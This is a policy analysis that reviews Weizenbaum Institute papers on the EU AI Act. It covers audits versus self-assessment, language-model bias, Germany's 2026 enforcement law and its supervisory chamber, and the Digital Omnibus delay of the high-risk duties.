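Auditing a product before sale costs money and delays its release, and there may be too few auditors. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations in autumn 2025. Participants complained of high compliance costs and said that notified bodies, which carry out the outside audits, had too little capacity. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it. With so few interviews, the study shows what companies worry about but not how large the costs are.

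If every maker of hiring, education or credit software needed an audit by a notified body, a shortage of these bodies could keep useful products off the market for months. Small companies would suffer most because they have less money to get through the wait. Regular repeat audits would lengthen the queue. Self-assessment avoids this delay. It makes the company that profits from a system responsible for checking it, and authorities can concentrate on suspicious cases.

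Berendt and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment reduces the administrative burden, but they estimate neither the cost of audits nor the number of auditors. They also quote the Commission's power under Article 43(6) but omit the next sentence, which requires the Commission to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so there is hardly any experience yet of how well self-assessment protects people.

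A shortage of auditors is a better argument for starting small than for having no audits. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require parts of the outside procedure instead of all of it. The Commission could begin with one domain where mistakes do serious harm and victims rarely notice them, such as hiring, and extend the duty as more auditors become available. The narrower version of the institute's proposal would fit this approach.

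Two of the paper's nine authors, Vasilios Danos and Fabian Langer, work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could earn money from compulsory audits. The paper states their employer but does not discuss this financial interest. The interest does not make the argument wrong, and most of the other authors work at universities or the institute.

Still, the proposal has moved closer to the testing industry since 2024, because Policy Paper 17 counts accredited assessment bodies as third parties if they are impartial. Under the procedure in Article 43(6), though, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, much as Wirecard did with its auditors. Notified bodies must meet legal rules on independence, and they can demand training data that a journalist would never see. They would probably catch some things that self-assessment misses, but they would not replace the researchers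 and journalists for whom the 2024 paper proposed access.

### Rotterdam, Workday and collective redress

Berendt and colleagues cite two cases to show that internal checks fail. In one, the city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud, and journalists showed in 2023 that it was biased. Policy Paper 17 says that the algorithm disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, but this is weak evidence of bias because most welfare recipients have low incomes. The 2024 paper reports more usefully that the algorithm often wrongly marked immigrants as likely fraudsters. The case is good evidence that outsiders can find serious harm, but the journalists had unusually deep access and could even vary the model's settings, which few auditors can do.

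The case of Workday, a US company whose software screens job applicants, is much weaker evidence. The paper presents it as if a court had established that the software disadvantaged people by race, age and disability. But its footnote cites a law firm's article reporting that the court had conditionally certified a claim of age discrimination. Such a decision lets people with similar complaints join one lawsuit, but does not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

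The paper also wrongly says that Article 77 of the AI Act allows organisations to sue on behalf of many people. Article 77 gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documents about high-risk systems. Collective lawsuits are instead possible under Article 110, which adds the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce under a 2020 EU directive. That directive protects consumers, so it may not help rejected job applicants. Some victims may therefore have to sue on their own, which makes the institute's call to fund legal help more important.

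### Bias in language models

Some kinds of bias would be hard to catch even with more audits of high-risk systems. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) examines how chatbots can favour certain social, cultural or political views. *Communications of the ACM* published the study in 2026. Stefan Schmid is a principal investigator at the institute, and Adrian Kuenzler, a law professor in Hong Kong, is a former fellow.

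A chatbot can be biased without saying anything false, for example by giving only the arguments in favour of a rent cap. The AI Act's rules on training data cover bias that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights or leads to illegal discrimination, which hardly describes a one-sided answer about rents. Kuenzler and Schmid add that most of the Act's safeguards apply before release, after which companies largely monitor themselves. The DSA covers a language model only if it is part of an online service within the law's scope.

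Annex III of the AI Act includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so the claim that neither law was designed with AI's influence on voting in mind goes too far. But a general chatbot has no such declared purpose, so most of the gap remains. The DSA has narrowed it a little, because OpenAI has had to assess ChatGPT's risks to elections and public debate since the service was designated a very large search engine.

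The study reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment. The Weizenbaum Institute headlined its press release, *Study* (2026), with the claim that AI can sway voter behaviour, but Kuenzler and Schmid did not themselves measure any effect on voters.

Kuenzler and Schmid propose more competition between AI companies and more say for users in how the companies design and train their models. They prefer this to stricter rules on content, which governments could abuse to suppress opinions. They concede that competition would not remove bias from individual models. People might also choose a chatbot that agrees with them and end up in the echo chambers that Kuenzler and Schmid warn about. The two are more concerned that public debate as a whole should contain many points of view. Competition could well help with that, but it would do less for someone who uses only one chatbot.

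## October 2025 to 2026: the German enforcement law and the EU's changes to the AI Act

The AI Act leaves each member state to choose the authorities that enforce it. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Its enforcement bill was still a ministry's draft that October, when Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) set out the institute's view in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Policy Paper 16).

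The draft made the Bundesnetzagentur the main market surveillance authority. This federal agency already regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Authorities that check products such as lifts would also check the AI inside them, and the financial regulator would supervise AI in banking. The ministry wanted to avoid splitting the work among many authorities, and it considered data protection authorities too inexperienced in product regulation to take the lead. Braun and colleagues accepted the choice because the agency already exists and is independent, but they had four main objections to the details. The government revised the draft before sending it to parliament in early 2026, and the law took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur 2026).

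### Federal supervision of state authorities

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, leaves most public administration to the states. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2003 that federal and state administrations are in principle separate. But the draft did not distinguish between companies and public bodies, so a federal agency would have checked how state schools use AI to grade pupils, state ministries to recruit staff and immigration offices to handle residence permits. Braun and colleagues concluded that no federal body should supervise state authorities' use of AI.

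The government's bill resolved this objection. Section 2(6) lets each state choose, under its own law, which authorities supervise its public bodies, and parliament kept the rule. This is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because Jonas Botta and other legal scholars had published the same criticism earlier, and Policy Paper 16 cites them for it.

The KI Bundesverband, the AI companies' association, objected in *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that the change splits supervision among the states. A company that sells the same grading software to schools in several states could indeed face different interpretations of one EU rule. But if the Basic Law forbids federal supervision here, an ordinary law cannot change that. Parliament could still improve coordination, and it provided for a joint committee of federal and state authorities.

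The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, asked in its opinion *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well. This request is compatible with the institute's argument, since it concerns companies and not the states' own offices. The final law left those products with the authorities that already check them.

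### The chamber for police, border and court systems

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires member states to have high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections supervised by either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions. These conditions come from the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in criminal justice and include the authority having its own public annual budget and members with experience in data protection.

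The draft gave the task to a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. Braun and colleagues doubted that this chamber was a separate authority. It had no budget of its own, and no law required its three members to know anything about data protection. Braun and colleagues recommended giving the task to the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection instead.

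The ministry had argued that a single agency would avoid conflicting interpretations of the Act. Braun and colleagues replied that fundamental rights matter more than product expertise when the police use AI. They added that the commissioner supervises how companies process data, and so does more than apply abstract rights.

The paper's case against the chamber is strong, but its solution fits badly with its own constitutional objection. Policing is mostly a state matter, and the commissioner is also a federal body. If no federal body may supervise state authorities, the commissioner could not have supervised the state police. The states' own data protection commissioners would have been the obvious choice, but the paper does not propose them.

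The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's official gazette, published the final law as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. The law keeps the chamber, with the same three members. The chamber may not accept instructions, its staff answer only to its members while working for it, and it must report to parliament every year. But it still relies on the agency's staff and funds, and the section on the chamber sets no qualifications for its members. The chamber also may not review whether the police met the conditions for a particular facial recognition search.

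The chamber is no longer responsible for the state police, so each state must now choose an authority for them that satisfies Article 74(8). State police forces are meanwhile gaining digital powers. In Policy Paper 19, the Weizenbaum Institute assessed a reform of Berlin's police law that extended such powers.

Another clause, which Policy Paper 16 does not discuss, also weakens independent supervision. The Bundesnetzagentur may act against federal tax authorities over their use of AI in tax matters only if the Finance Ministry agrees. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and supervises its own tax administration. This is hard to reconcile with Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires supervisory authorities to be impartial.

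### Tests approved by silence

Under the draft, a company that wanted to test a high-risk system on real people before selling it had to submit a plan, and it had permission if it heard nothing within 30 days. Braun and colleagues wanted to require explicit approval, because otherwise a risky test could go ahead without anyone checking it. Article 60 of the AI Act allows either rule.

The draft's rule protects small companies from an authority that never answers. The Act's other conditions still apply, including, in most cases, participants' informed consent. But a job applicant who agrees to take part can hardly judge whether the test is well designed, which is the authority's job. Parliament kept the rule and extended it to AI in products.

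### Fines for public bodies

The draft exempted public bodies from fines. Braun and colleagues argued that the AI Act does not allow this. Under Article 99(8), member states "shall" lay down rules on "to what extent" authorities may impose fines on public bodies. The institute reads this to mean that a state can limit the fines but not abolish them.

A comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the paper does not make, supports this reading. Under Article 83(7) of the GDPR, member states "may" lay down rules on "whether and to what extent" public bodies pay fines. Germany used that freedom to exempt its authorities. The AI Act has a very similar sentence without the word "whether", so its drafters may well have meant to remove the choice of exempting public bodies. The comparison does not settle the matter, because "to what extent" could include no fines at all,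 and the EU could have used plainer words if it had wanted to end a known German exemption.

Braun and colleagues also answer the practical objection that such fines only move public money between budgets. They argue that a fine still hurts the office that pays it, and that a person suffers the same harm whether a company or an authority caused it.

Parliament kept the exemption. If a German city used a biased fraud-detection algorithm, as Rotterdam did, it would pay no fine. The market surveillance authority could still order changes, but it would normally first have to inform the body that oversees the city and let that body comment.

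The exemption also undermines the law's fine of up to €50,000 for failing to carry out a required assessment of an AI system's effects on fundamental rights, because this duty falls largely on public bodies. The law is more useful against private employers, which can be fined up to the same amount for refusing to give a rejected applicant the explanation required by the AI Act.

### The hearing and the votes

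The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on the bill (BT-Drs. 21/4594) on 23 March 2026. None came from the institute, though Botta was one of the ten. The others included Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, several industry representatives, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur and the federal data protection commissioner.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lists the changes that the committee made on 10 June. None of them affected the chamber's independence or the exemption from fines. The committee tasked the agency's coordination centre with offering training and required the government to review the supervisory structure after 18 months and again after three years. It also resolved to consult academics and civil society every six months, which partly meets the institute's request for more outside expertise.

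Policy Paper 16 had also called for a public register of AI systems. The committee added a register only for AI in critical infrastructure, and the public cannot see it.

The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted for the bill in committee. The Greens voted against it, complaining that the changes largely ignored the experts. They wanted to move the chamber's work to an independent office, like the one German law requires for the DSA. The Left abstained because it thought that a chamber run by the agency's own leadership probably breached EU law. So the institute's doubts about the chamber had support in parliament only from the opposition. The far-right AfD opposed the bill, citing 43 new posts at the agency and extra costs of €49 million a year.

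The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to send it to the two chambers' mediation committee had failed. The TÜV association, which represents testing companies, welcomed the agency's central role and asked for a quick start, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

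### The Digital Omnibus and overlapping rules

On 19 November 2025, while Germany was still working on its enforcement law, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, two regulations to simplify EU digital law. One amends the AI Act, and the other mainly concerns data protection, data sharing and cybersecurity. In *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues (2026) assessed both proposals for the institute and the German Society for Law and Informatics. The statement appeared in March 2026 as Policy Paper 20.

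They argue that most of the individual laws have sensible aims and that the trouble comes from how the laws interact. They distinguish three situations:

- **Duplication.** Several laws demand much the same thing. A company may have to assess one system's risks under the AI Act and again under the GDPR. A single cyberattack can trigger reports under four different laws.
- **Possible conflict.** Two laws cover the same matter and it is unclear which prevails. Many EU laws apply "without prejudice to" another law, which does not tell a company what to do when the two collide. The Data Governance Act is clearer, because it expressly gives data protection law priority.
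- **Missing coordination.** Two laws deal with different questions but still affect each other. If an AI system outside the high-risk tier harms someone, a court might use the AI Act's high-risk rules to judge whether its maker was careful enough. Nobody knows yet whether courts will do so.

The paper recommends letting one report or assessment count under several laws to reduce duplication, and setting explicit rules for which law takes priority when they conflict. It also recommends that the Commission correct translations, since all language versions are equally binding. In one DSA provision, the German text says "very large online search" where the English text refers to very large online platforms.

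Braun and colleagues conclude from this that deregulation will not solve the problem. This is convincing for conflicts, because a shorter law can still contradict another one, but less so for duplication. Deleting one of two identical duties would help at once, and the paper lists deletion as an option. It does not estimate what any of the overlaps cost.

The paper also ends up closer to deregulation than its opening suggests. It says that the Omnibus will hardly reduce companies' work, and that a real reduction might require immunity from fines or even partly replacing checks before sale with liability afterwards. Four months earlier, Policy Paper 17 had called for independent audits before sale, so the institute does not have a single position on such checks. The two papers have different authors, and one author of the later paper, Malte Grützmacher, works at a commercial law firm.

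### Verdicts on the proposal

Article 4 of the original Act, on AI literacy, requires providers and deployers to make sure that their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission proposed that it and the member states should merely encourage this, arguing that a uniform duty does not suit every company.

Braun and colleagues want to keep the Article 4 duty and point out that what it requires of a company already depends on the context. Other articles require training only in particular situations, such as the oversight of high-risk systems, so without Article 4 an employer whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters would probably have no training duty. They concede that the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so the immediate loss would be small. The duty matters more as a guide to interpreting other rules.

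To find out whether a CV-ranking tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, its maker may need to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the original Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the proposed Article 4a would extend it to other AI systems and to deployers.

The paper welcomes this because bias also occurs outside high-risk systems, but it expects little effect. A company would have to show that the data were necessary, that other data would not do and that their use was proportionate. Some tests do not need such data. Hartmann and colleagues, for instance, audited hate speech filters just by swapping the names of groups in sentences. That method would be less useful for a hiring tool that picks up ethnic origin indirectly, for example from an applicant's address.

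**Mid-sized companies.** The Act already lightens some duties for small and medium-sized companies, such as technical documentation. The Commission wanted to extend much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category. Braun and colleagues approve, but expect little practical benefit. They object that the smallest firms would keep an extra privilege in quality management, and recommend one level of relief for all these companies, partly because companies might restructure to stay below a threshold. A single level would still have an upper threshold, so it would only reduce this problem. Braun and colleagues also praise finer gradations shortly before they recommend abolishing them.

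The Commission proposed EU-level "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. The paper supports them on condition that data protection authorities take part, as they must in national sandboxes.

A provider that decides its Annex III system poses no significant risk must register this decision in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish that duty. Without the entry, outsiders might never learn that a company had exempted its own product. Braun and colleagues accept much of the Commission's reasoning but warn that the database would become less useful to supervisors, and they ask for a second look at systems used in courts. The response is surprisingly mild for an institute that argues elsewhere for outside scrutiny.

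On data protection, the second regulation would count information as personal data only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. Critics such as the privacy organisation noyb say this wording goes beyond the EU Court of Justice's rulings, and Braun and colleagues want it changed to match them. They welcome easier use of data for research, which would benefit their own institutions, but reject a definition of scientific research with more than 20 criteria. They also find it unclear whether a new article on AI would create a new legal ground for using personal data or only restate an existing one.

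### The amendment of July 2026

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI part of the Omnibus as the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun, and set new dates for those duties (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
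|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These are the latest start dates that the Commission had proposed. Under its plan, the duties could have started earlier if the Commission found that standards and other support were ready. Braun and colleagues had considered a delay justifiable if it was temporary and depended on such criteria. They had also asked for safeguards during the delay, especially for systems already on sale.

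The practical case for the delay is strong. A vendor of hiring software would have had to comply in August 2026, when the Official Journal listed no harmonised standards for the Act yet. In Germany, the authority responsible for checking that vendor had received its powers only four days earlier. Companies would have spent money on their own interpretations, and some might have had to start again once the standards appeared.

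Others rejected any delay. In the Bundestag, the Left called on the government to oppose every postponement or weakening of AI rules at EU level. The best argument for this position is that the delay harms the people the Act should protect. For 16 more months, an employer can use a ranking tool that has never gone through the Act's conformity assessment. The effect may last longer, because under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on sale when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The delay also creates a bad incentive, since the companies that help write the standards gain time when the standards are late.

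The delay with interim safeguards that the institute proposed would have answered part of this criticism. For example, the EU could have required companies to register their hiring tools and tell applicants about them from August 2026, since neither duty depends on a technical standard.

Besides loosening the rules, the amendment banned AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, with effect from December 2026. For machinery, it removed an overlap of the kind that Policy Paper 20 describes. According to the Bundestag committee's report, the EU moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the products' own safety law is the main law, and the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that law by August 2028. Companies therefore have one main set of rules to follow, but the level of protection now depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

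Other parts of the Act started on time. From 2 August 2026, new transparency duties applied and authorities could penalise violations, according to *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), which the digital industry association Bitkom published two days earlier. Bitkom complained that too many questions were still open.
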